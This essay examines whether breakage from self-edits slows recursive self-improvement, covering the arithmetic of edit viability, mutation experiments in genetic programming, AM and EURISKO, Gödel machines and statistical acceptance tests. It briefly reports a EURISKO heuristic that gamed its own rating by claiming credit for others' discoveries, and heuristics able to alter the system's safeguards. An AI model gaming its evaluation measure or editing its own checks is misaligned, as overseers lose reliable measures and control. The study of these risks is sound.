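# Is self-modification fragile enough to slow recursive self-improvement?

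## What it would mean for breakage to slow self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which gains in an AI system make it better at producing the next gains. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good (1965), who imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), an essay on today's AI companies, opens with Good's words.

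Parts of the loop are now ordinary engineering. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that revise their own outputs, rewrite the programs around them, train on data they generated or carry out AI research. Writers disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help improve models, and others only when this feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously. The wider sense is close to the one in a second survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026). It is more useful for studying breakage because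 edits can break a system at any degree of autonomy.

Good overstated his case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it need not if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of some input such as computing power. Breakage is a more mundane possible obstacle. A system that rewrites itself can introduce bugs, and if it does so often enough, the bugs might cancel out the gains.

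Self-modification here means a system changing its own code, instructions, memory or weights in a way that affects how it later behaves. Most systems that do this today are built around a language model, and they can change the scaffold, the text that the model reads, or the model's weights. The scaffold is an ordinary program that gives the model tools, prompts and a workflow (Chen and colleagues call it the harness). Editing it is an ordinary code change, such as adding a search tool or changing the rule for retrying failed steps. Much of what steers the model is plain text, including the instructions it reads before each task and the notes it keeps from earlier ones, and a system can rewrite that text without changing any code. The weights are the numbers that the neural network learns in training, and a system changes its own weights by producing or choosing the data for another round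 of training. Errors in code are usually easier to notice because bad code tends to crash, while a system with bad instructions or weights usually still produces answers.

Whatever writes the change is the editor. It may be the system under revision or a separate model.

### What an edit can damage

The most obvious kind of damage stops the system from running. For example, if a coding agent leaves out a bracket when editing its own source file, the next version crashes on start-up. This kind of fault is easy to find because any attempt to use the system exposes it.

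A silent regression leaves a system running but worse at something, without raising an error. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) had a small language model revise a set of instructions that had nothing wrong with it. Of the 30 revisions, 27 still worked, but those 27 scored 19 points lower on average. A good test suite catches some of these regressions. But a neutral edit, one that leaves the program still passing all its tests, can also be a silent regression if no test covers the part that got worse.

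The next kind of damage is the loss of the ability to edit, which has no real counterpart in ordinary software. An agent might rewrite its own file-editing tool so that it can still answer questions but can no longer save changes. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold, guards against this by discarding any new version that fails to compile or can no longer edit a codebase. That check would miss a subtler form of damage, in which the system can still edit but can no longer learn reliably. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when seemingly rational changes to a learning system destroy the conditions it needs to keep learning, for instance by moving it into a family of models too large for the data it has. Such a system can still run and rewrite itself, but success on the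 examples it has seen no longer guarantees success on new ones.

Lastly, the measure of success can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, new candidates were setting records on its internal development score while the external target stayed flat. The system detected the gap and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate, so the damage was temporary in this case. The usual protection is a held-out test, a set of tasks that neither the editor nor the selection step has seen. Such drift matters especially in a self-improvement loop, because the whole loop may depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher score on coding benchmarks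 means a better ability to self-modify. Where that assumption fails, scores can rise for a long time while the system gets no better at making the next edit.

Viability, the share of attempted edits that leave a working system, covers only part of this list. It captures crashes and, if the test for "working" includes making an edit, a lost ability to edit. Silent regressions and a drifting measure don't affect it, so a system with 95% viability could be getting steadily worse.

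### Breakage as a constant cost

Over one generation of edits, the pace of improvement is a product of four numbers:

pace = attempts × share that work × share of those that help × mean gain

An invented system makes 100 edits to itself per generation. Half of the edits leave it working, a tenth of those help, and each helpful edit adds 1 point on some benchmark. The gain is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 points. If no edit broke the system, the gain would be 10 points, so eliminating breakage could at most double the pace. The same kind of limit applies to real systems. One started with a viability (the share of edits that leave the system working) of 43%, as calculated by He, so eliminating breakage could multiply its supply of working versions by at most about 2.3. In the invented example, the larger waste is the 45 edits that work but don't help. Raising the helpful share of working edits from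 10% to 30% would triple the pace, more than perfect viability could.

All this assumes that a broken edit uses up one attempt and does no lasting damage. Two practices make that true: screening, which means testing an edited system before deciding whether to keep it, and rollback, which means returning to an earlier working version after a bad edit. With both in place, at 50% viability, ten working edits take about twenty attempts. Without them, each edit builds on the last, even if the last one broke something, so a run of ten edits survives only if all ten work. If edits fail independently, that happens about once in 1,024 tries. Long runs are likely to fail even when editing is careful. At 99% viability, a run of ten survives about 90% of the time, but a run of a hundred survives only 37% of the time.

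Many systems keep an archive of earlier versions, any of which can be the starting point for the next edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent cannot rewrite the procedure that maintains the archive and picks which version to edit next, so an edit that ruins the agent cannot also disable the means of undoing it. If a system can edit its own tests and backups, one bad edit may break both the system and its means of repair, and the argument that each breakage causes a constant loss no longer holds.

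Changes to a model's weights can be tested and reverted, just as changes to code can. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works through practice tasks at night, writes edits to fix the failures it finds, and keeps an edit only when tests clearly favour it. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, had four such nights and kept an edit on only one of them. The next night's edits did harm in two tests, so the agent withdrew them and kept the last good version of its weights. The agent lost time on the nights without a kept edit, but the harmful edits did not leave it worse than before.

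A change is harder to roll back once it has spread beyond the system that made it. Developers can reverse a bad weight update, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share spreads to the other agents.

The product formula also overstates the gain when screening is imperfect, because it doesn't subtract the harm from bad edits that pass the tests. Suppose that 5 of the invented system's 50 working edits improve it by 1 point each and 10 worsen it by 1 point each. If the tests catch all ten harmful edits, the gain stays at 5 points. If they miss three, it drops to 2, and if they miss five, it drops to zero. Viability is 50% in all three cases. For a system with reliable rollback, which can undo edits that crash, the quality of the tests may therefore matter much more than the number of crashes.

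### Breakage as a cost that grows

If a constant share of self-modifications break the system, self-improvement is slower but can still accelerate. Breakage stops the acceleration only if the share of modifications that work falls from one generation to the next faster than the number of attempts rises.

If the helpful share and the mean gain stay fixed, the pace is proportional to the number of attempts times their viability. When attempts grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation and viability changes by a factor of 0.8, the pace changes by a factor of 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so the loop still speeds up. If viability changes by a factor of 0.7, the product is 0.91 and each generation adds less than the one before. The pace stays constant when viability changes by a factor of 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

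After five generations, the invented system makes about 371 attempts in both versions, up from 100 at the start. In the milder version, its viability has dropped from 50% to 16%, but about 61 edits now work, up from 50. In the harsher version, viability has dropped to 8% and only 31 edits work. The system still improves in the harsher version, but its gains shrink each generation, from 5 points to 4.55 to 4.14, and their total never exceeds about 56 points. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown unless we also know how the number of attempts changed over the same period.

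The number of attempts can also rise for reasons unrelated to the loop. A company that buys 30% more computers gets 30% more attempts from the same system. Cunningham and colleagues exclude such cases by calling acceleration self-sustaining only when AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their basic models, this condition holds when a 1% improvement in the existing stock of algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, counting all the ways the stock affects the rate. Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale, the condition holds if one more unit of capability makes AI research and development at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and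 think it has been increasing. That estimate is based on reported speed-ups of engineers, so it presumably already includes some of the slowdown from broken code.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model that relates more closely to breakage. The model has a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. In this formula, a is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev calls χ operational closure, which is the fraction of the potential gain that survives evaluation and integration and reaches the successor system. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra computing power or staff speeds up progress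 without changing R. Attempts wasted at a constant rate likewise slow progress without changing R. If viability fell as capability rose, however, the effect would be like that of a larger σ and could push R below 1.

Operational closure (χ) is the closest published concept to viability, but it differs in a way that weakens the conclusion about constant losses. Viability accounts for failed attempts, whereas χ discounts what each successful gain contributes to later research. Even a steady loss in that contribution lowers R, which can push a loop below the threshold of 1 unless it starts well above it. In the weakest of Burtsev's self-amplifying scenarios, R peaks at only about 1.06, and losing a further tenth of the transmitted gain would keep it under 1 throughout. These settings are illustrative, and nobody has measured χ. The model also allows χ to depend on the scale of operation, since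 human review and experimental capacity can become limiting as throughput rises. In that case, more attempts would lead to more losses, and the two factors in the arithmetic above would no longer be independent.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time each generation takes plays a pivotal and neglected role in any intelligence explosion. If each generation yields 0.91 times as much as the last but takes only 0.8 times as long, the gain per month rises even as the gain per generation falls. Screening can reduce breakage but lengthen generations, because thorough tests take time, and the tests that find silent regressions generally take longer than the ones that find crashes.

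This arithmetic doesn't show whether viability will rise or fall. A better system is presumably a better editor, which should make broken edits rarer, but it is often also larger and more intricate, which could make them more common. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that several kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Settling the question for any particular system requires measuring how often edits break it and whether that rate rises or falls as the system improves.

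## Random edits to programs: genetic programming and mutation experiments

Random edits, made without any understanding of the code, show how often a program breaks under the least capable editor. This is a useful baseline, because an editor that understands the code should do less damage. Most of the measurements come from genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection, and from experiments that apply similar edits to ordinary software.

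Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, typically a few hundred. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it does on a set of test cases, and the fitter programs become the parents of the next generation. Mutation makes a random change to one parent, such as deleting an instruction. Crossover builds a child from two parents. The programs are usually trees, with an operation such as addition at each fork and an input or a number at each tip, so crossover can replace a subtree of one parent with a subtree from the other.

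Suppose the goal is a formula for x² + x, and fitness depends on the total error at x = 1, 2 and 3. One parent computes x × x + 1, which has a total error of 3, and the other computes (x + 2) × 2. If crossover replaces the "1" in the first parent with the "x" from the second, the child computes x × x + x, which is correct. If the "x" replaces "x × x" instead, the child computes x + 1 and the error rises to 11. Each parent has five subtrees, so crossover can make 25 such replacements in the first parent. Three reduce the error, two leave it unchanged and 20 increase it.

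### How often a random edit does no harm

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tried random edits on 22 programs, including the search tool grep, the database redis and four simple sorting algorithms. Each edit copied a piece of code, deleted a piece or swapped two pieces, so no edit wrote new code. The team edited source code and assembly code, the machine instructions a compiler produces from the source. For each program and each kind of edit, they made at least 200 variants with one edit each and ran the program's tests on them. They edited only code that the tests run, since a change anywhere else would have passed automatically.

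On average, 36.8% of the variants compiled and passed every test, which makes those edits neutral. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Software is less brittle than people tend to think, largely because there are many correct ways to write the same computation. For example, quicksort splits a list in two and sorts each part, and either part can be sorted first. Schulte and colleagues examined by hand 35 neutral variants of another algorithm, bubble sort, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different white space, ten changed internal values that never reached the output, and six did some redundant work.

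Weak tests account for part of the 36.8%. On average, 26.7% of edits were neutral in the sorting algorithms, whose tests exercise every instruction, and 29.8% in four benchmark programs with more than a thousand tests each. The share rose to 43.7% in everyday software, where the tests ran only about 38% of the statements on average. Some of the extra neutral edits there presumably broke behavior that the tests didn't check, so 25% to 30% is probably a better estimate of how often a random edit is truly harmless.

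The team also gave bubble sort a much weaker test, which checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing. 84.8% of the variants passed, compared with about 27% under the full tests. Out of 100 random edits to bubble sort, then, about 15 make it fail to compile or crash, 58 make it sort wrongly without crashing, and 27 do no harm. A system that screened its edits only for these failures to run would keep about 58 of the 73 harmful ones.

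### Many edits in a row

If each random edit has a 36.8% chance of being neutral and the edits are independent, a sequence of ten edits will be entirely neutral about once in 22,000 tries. Testing each edit and undoing it if it isn't neutral would yield ten neutral edits in about 27 attempts.

Schulte and colleagues carried such a chain much further. They made random edits to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, keeping only the neutral ones, until they had 100 programs that were each 250 neutral edits away from the original. Only about 26% of random edits to the original were neutral. At that rate, 250 unscreened edits in a row would all be neutral about once in 10¹⁴⁶ tries, whereas with screening each step takes about four attempts.

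The share of neutral edits rose as edits accumulated. Programs that tolerate edits have more surviving descendants, so screening unintentionally favours tolerance. The programs also got longer, partly by adding useless instructions, but tolerance still rose slightly when the team discarded any variant longer than the original. The experiment tested only one tiny program, and staying correct is much easier than improving.

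To test whether random edits can improve a program, they planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, held back the tests that would reveal them, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed a held-back test. The variants repaired 12 of the 55 bugs, mostly by changing code more than five lines away from the bug. But only 207 of the 55,000 variants, or about one in 270, repaired anything. If edits that failed the ordinary tests are included, roughly one random edit in 700 fixed a bug. The true rate may be lower, since passing one extra test doesn't guarantee a proper repair.

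About 37% of random edits leave the program working, so eliminating breakage would make these repairs at most 2.7 times faster. An editor that fixed the bug with one in ten of its working edits would make them about 27 times faster. Breakage is therefore a much smaller handicap for a random editor than not knowing what to change.

### Crossover and inactive code

Crossover is a rougher edit than copying or deleting a statement because it can replace a large part of a program at once. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several studies that found genetic operators more likely to worsen a program than to improve it, although many crossovers don't change fitness. One of these studies is *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming* (Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf, 1996). Early researchers were surprised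 to find that their programs filled up with code that did nothing. They called this code "introns", after the non-coding stretches inside genes, and they called the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness "bloat".

A popular explanation is that introns protect the working code. If a program has 100 working instructions and 100 inactive ones, about half of all random cuts land in the working part. If it has 9,900 inactive instructions, only about one in a hundred does. More of the padded program's children work as well as it does, so the padding spreads.

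Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, measured how strong this protection can be. He bred populations of 500 trees, using crossover without mutation, on a standard problem in which two binary inputs select which of four others to output. In a typical run, generation 312 was the first in which every tree gave the right output for all 64 possible inputs. In generation 400, a typical tree had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 had any effect on its output.

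Most of the protection came from subtrees whose output is always the same. If one input of an AND operation is always 0, the output is always 0, so the code feeding the other input can change freely. In the 500 generations after generation 312, Langdon found that crossover had changed only code inside these constant subtrees in 99.6% of children, and fewer than one in 200 of those children lost fitness. Only about two children per generation had changes in exposed code, and about 40% of those lost fitness. In total, about 2.7 of the 500 children in each generation were worse than their parents. The rate was this low because few edits reached the exposed code, which was roughly a hundred times more fragile than the protected code.

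It is less clear that protection is why the inactive code accumulates. Ratle and Sebag's *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* gives two other explanations. One is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped finding improvements drifts towards long programs. The other is that crossover produces children that are on average the same size as their parents, but the small ones are usually less fit, so selection removes them and the average size rises. Langdon saw this in his own populations.

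Ratle and Sebag built a system without crossover to test whether evolution needs introns. It stores a set of probabilities for building programs, generates each new population from them, and adjusts them towards the best programs and away from the worst. Program size stayed almost constant, while in standard genetic programming it exploded on the same problem. The system also found the target physical law in five of 20 runs. Ratle and Sebag had argued in advance that if it did well without introns, the role of introns had been overestimated. But a system without crossover has no destructive crossover to guard against, so the protection theory also predicts little bloat there. The experiment shows that programs can evolve without introns, but not that introns are useless where crossover is present. Ratle and Sebag mention earlier work in which removing introns every generation made ordinary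 genetic programming perform significantly worse.

### What happens over thousands of generations

Langdon ran his populations for much longer than earlier researchers had. By generation 4,000 of a typical run, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the code that affected any tree's output fitted into 721 positions. Almost the whole population shared the same 82 working nodes, and the working code had changed little for thousands of generations. These populations had already solved their problem, so changing that code could not improve them. When a problem is still unsolved, code that has no effect on output is a handicap. Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that it makes a program harder to improve as well as harder to damage. If edits break a program less often over time, it can therefore be because they no longer reach the code that affects its output.

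The growth also seems to have a limit. Once the trees are so large that crossover damages the working core less than once per generation, every child is equally fit, so selection has nothing to act on and tree size varies at random. Langdon estimated that this happens when tree size is about the population size times the core size, or roughly 250,000 nodes in his main experiments. He then ran ten populations of 50 trees for 100,000 generations each, expecting a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was about 42,500 nodes, which is the same order of magnitude as his estimate, though individual trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before shrinking again.

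These ten runs are a nearly pure case of screening keeping breakage in check. None collapsed over 100,000 generations of blind edits, but eight never fully solved the problem, which Langdon had expected with such small populations.

### How the code is written and who edits it

The same algorithm can be much more fragile in one form than in another. In Schulte and colleagues' experiments on fully tested sorting programs, 42% of random edits to quicksort's assembly code were neutral when it was compiled from C++, but only 11.4% were when it was compiled from OCaml. Across their main set of programs, the share of neutral edits did not differ systematically between source and assembly code, so a higher-level form isn't necessarily sturdier.

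In *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) changed only where crossover could cut a program. Each instruction in their programs consists of an operation and its two inputs. The usual format stores the instructions in one long row, so crossover can split an instruction and join its operation to inputs that belonged to another. On ten formula-finding problems, with 50 runs per method on each, crossover generally found better formulas when it kept instructions whole, even though the edits were still as random as before.

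AM, a mathematical discovery program that Douglas Lenat presented in 1976, benefited from a similar fit between edits and code. It looked for new concepts by modifying the definitions of old ones, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Each definition was a short piece of Lisp code that checked whether something was an example of the concept. For instance, the definition of a set of sets checked that an object was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

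*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Many mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another mathematical idea. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits stopped producing useful results.

EURISKO, AM's successor, modified itself in the full sense, because its heuristics could rewrite one another. At first, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them over a page long, and edits to them "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". Over several years, Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of small labelled fields, each with a narrow purpose, such as specifying what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce a high share of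 valuable heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that the representation of knowledge is crucial to forming theories.

Lenat still thought large programs were delicate, and wrote that any random change to one was likely to cause an error. That is compatible with 36.8% of random edits passing the tests, since nearly two-thirds failed. He also wanted edits that produced something new and useful, which is a much stricter standard than passing the old tests.

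The editor's knowledge also mattered. In EURISKO's simulation of evolving animals, random mutation made almost no progress, but progress was fast once heuristics began to link related changes, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat. EURISKO could also learn from a bad edit. It once replaced an AND with an OR in a heuristic's conditions, and the new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never more useful. EURISKO deleted it and added a permanent rule against making that kind of change, so in this small case breakage made later breakage rarer.

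Some of EURISKO's other edits were more dangerous. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a promising conjecture. The program did not crash, but the rating no longer measured usefulness. The heuristics could alter all of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat moved part of the code into a small protected core that they could not modify. Another heuristic's rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always caused bugs.

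Lenat reported only a few success rates. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in roughly 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics. In circuit design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. He gave no such figures for edits to heuristics before and after he split them into small fields, so the size of that improvement is unknown. Lenat also did some of the screening himself. While EURISKO was designing fleets for a naval wargame, he went through its output after every 12 hours or so of computing and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win that followed. He also admitted that his explanation was circular, since he had drawn its criteria from the same successes and failures it was meant to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich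 called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. The controlled crossover experiments are therefore stronger evidence than Lenat's history that short, well-separated pieces of code are safer to edit, though his history is closer to self-improvement.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO and gave a different explanation for why AM stalled. AM's most impressive step was to derive numbers from collections of objects by treating all collections of the same size as equivalent. This edit broke nothing and added a useful concept, but AM used the heuristic behind it only once, because the heuristic recognised only a few kinds of equivalence between lists and represented the numbers in a form that it could not work on.

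## Proving a change before making it: the Gödel machine

Lenat protected EURISKO from its own edits by putting part of its code where the program could not change it. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

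### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself.

The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it can use without proving them. The designers have to supply axioms about how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial code is, how the environment may behave, and how much various events add to or subtract from the machine's reward. They also have to define the machine's utility, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a programmer can write a program that prints its own text.

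The searcher tries out small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add only axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines and direct readings of the machine's memory, so an invalid step never enters a proof. Alongside the proof, each program can write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software. The searcher then checks whether the last line of the proof is the "target theorem" for that rewrite:

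expected utility of running the rewrite at time t > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite worth 10 points, but if it kept searching it would soon find another worth 15, and installing the first would rule out the second. Continuing to search is then worth more than 10 points, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite and the machine doesn't install it.

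Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. It assumes that the utility function is formally defined and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, any rewrite that the machine carries out after proving the target theorem is "globally optimal", in the sense that running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a rewrite.

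The proof also covers damage that appears only later, because utility counts rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime. A rewrite that helps today but ruins the proof searcher fails the test unless the gain outweighs the loss. For example, Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time if the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one. This requirement would rule out what one EURISKO heuristic did, which was to raise its own rating by getting itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

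### Few useful changes have a proof

A Gödel machine avoids harmful edits only as far as its axioms are true. If an axiom about the environment is wrong, the machine can correctly derive that a harmful edit is beneficial. If the axioms contradict each other, it can prove anything, including the target theorem for every possible rewrite. Because utility is an expected value, even an edit correctly proved beneficial can turn out badly by chance.

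The larger problem is that a Gödel machine can prove very few useful changes beneficial. For example, a coding agent might be able to add a tool for testing its code before submitting it. Most programmers would expect this to help, but to prove it, a Gödel machine would need a formal description of the agent's language model, with its billions of weights, and of the tasks users will give it. It would have to prove that the model will call the tool at the right moments and interpret the results correctly, and that the extra solved tasks are worth the time spent on testing. It would also have to prove that adding the tool now is better than continuing to search. Nobody knows how to write down most of the premises these proofs need. A developer would instead try the agent on a few hundred tasks with and without the tool, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses roughly this kind of test in place of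 proof.

Some changes are easier to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only needs to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either exactly, and the switch takes a negligible part of its lifetime. Small rewrites are also generally easier to justify than total ones. But many changes that improve an AI agent, such as a new tool or a better prompt, alter its behaviour in ways that can only be evaluated by trying them.

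Even when a proof exists, finding it can take a very long time. The initial searcher divides its time among possible proof programs and gives longer ones exponentially less. If the programming language has ten instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needs only 20 steps to produce its proof, the search could take about 63,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in the sense that this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine can later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one. Designers today could use a language model to suggest proofs, which would shorten the search but wouldn't supply the missing premises.

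*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the design to language models and carries over the optimality guarantee. Someone still has to provide the axioms and the utility function from outside.

In the formula for the pace of improvement, almost every edit by a Gödel machine with true axioms works and helps, but the number of edits is close to zero. Schmidhuber's reply that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either" is unconvincing, because programmers improve software every day without proving that their changes help. Schmidhuber's own earlier self-modifying systems did not use proofs either. They periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward over the system's lifetime, a form of rollback.

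### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A more fundamental difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement S. If the system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable could prove this conditional for every statement, including "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

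This causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a successor:

1. The agent acts only when it has proved, from its axioms, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
3. It can't work out every future action of the successor in advance, especially if the successor is more capable. It has to argue that whatever the successor does will be safe because the successor will have proved it safe.
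4. That argument assumes that if the axioms prove an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe directly.

The agent can therefore approve the successor's individual actions, but not the successor in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering changes to its source code can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

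Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But the obstacle may leave fewer such proofs to find. It may affect even the faster proof searcher, since finding proofs sooner is valuable only if what they prove is true.

One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker set of axioms, which a stronger system can prove reliable. Each generation then has to be logically weaker than the last, so a system that starts a fixed number of levels up eventually runs out of levels. Another way is to change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces provability with "assertibility", but the agent then proves only that success is assertible before activating a successor, which is weaker than proving that the successor will succeed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge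 and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two that avoid this. Any such logic must give up at least one of the assumptions that lead to the contradiction, such as the rule that an agent knows everything it can prove.

A third approach gives up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its properties as it modifies itself. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem assumes that the agent makes no error about which action its future self will find best, which is a demanding condition. Any error weakens the guarantee by the same amount, and the problem disappears only if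 learning drives the error towards zero. *Seeking Collaborators* notes that trusting someone is easy if you can predict everything they will do, but that this isn't realistic.

The obstacle is serious for a machine that requires proof before it makes a change. It probably has little effect on today's self-modifying systems, because their developers already accept some chance that an edit is harmful.

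### Statistical tests in place of proofs

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule that a system must justify each change before adopting it, but accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. The system compares the old and new versions on fresh test cases and adopts the new one only if the evidence passes a threshold. It also divides a fixed error budget among all the tests it will ever run. With a budget of 5%, for example, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

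This requires more testing, especially for small gains. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 2,000 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement on the first attempt, compared with about 200,000 for a 1-point improvement.

They tried the method on a program for calculating integrals that adjusted its own precision setting, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When the program kept any change that looked better on eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement, and the program ended up solving 75.8% of its tasks. With the statistical test, the program accepted no such changes and solved 77.7%, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. When tasks required higher accuracy, the eight-comparison check made no mistakes either, so the extra testing gained nothing.

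Testing a change can also take far less time than making it. In another experiment, an image classifier trained in two rounds with different learning rates. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points in a test of 25,000 image draws, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but was no better in the test, so the system rejected it. All the training took about four hours, and each test took about half a minute.

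A lifetime error budget could still stop self-improvement altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite. Each new test gets a smaller share of the budget, so the standard of evidence keeps rising until useful changes can't meet it. A system can avoid this by gathering stronger evidence over time.

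Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set the looser goal of limiting the share of bad changes among those accepted. They compared acceptance rules for agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, using two language models on each of three benchmarks. The simplest rule accepted any change that raised the validation score, and 45.6% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. With their method, TRUST, the figure was 2.8%.

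The difference in final performance was much smaller. Averaged over the six combinations, agents gained 24.8 points with TRUST and about 23.6 with the simple rule. The simple rule let through many bad changes, but it also accepted about half of the real improvements, compared with about 14% for TRUST. The two strictest rules accepted only three changes in all their runs, so most of their agents didn't improve. In these experiments, excessive caution reduced gains far more than accepting bad edits did. TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than its results, because with the settings used it only ensures that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes make the agent worse by 10 points or more.

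### When self-edits destroy the conditions for learning

A higher test score can mislead if the system also changes the kind of model it uses to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin study this problem in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Like the Gödel machine, their agents need a formal proof before each edit. Their proof only has to show an immediate rise in utility, based on the data at hand, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life.

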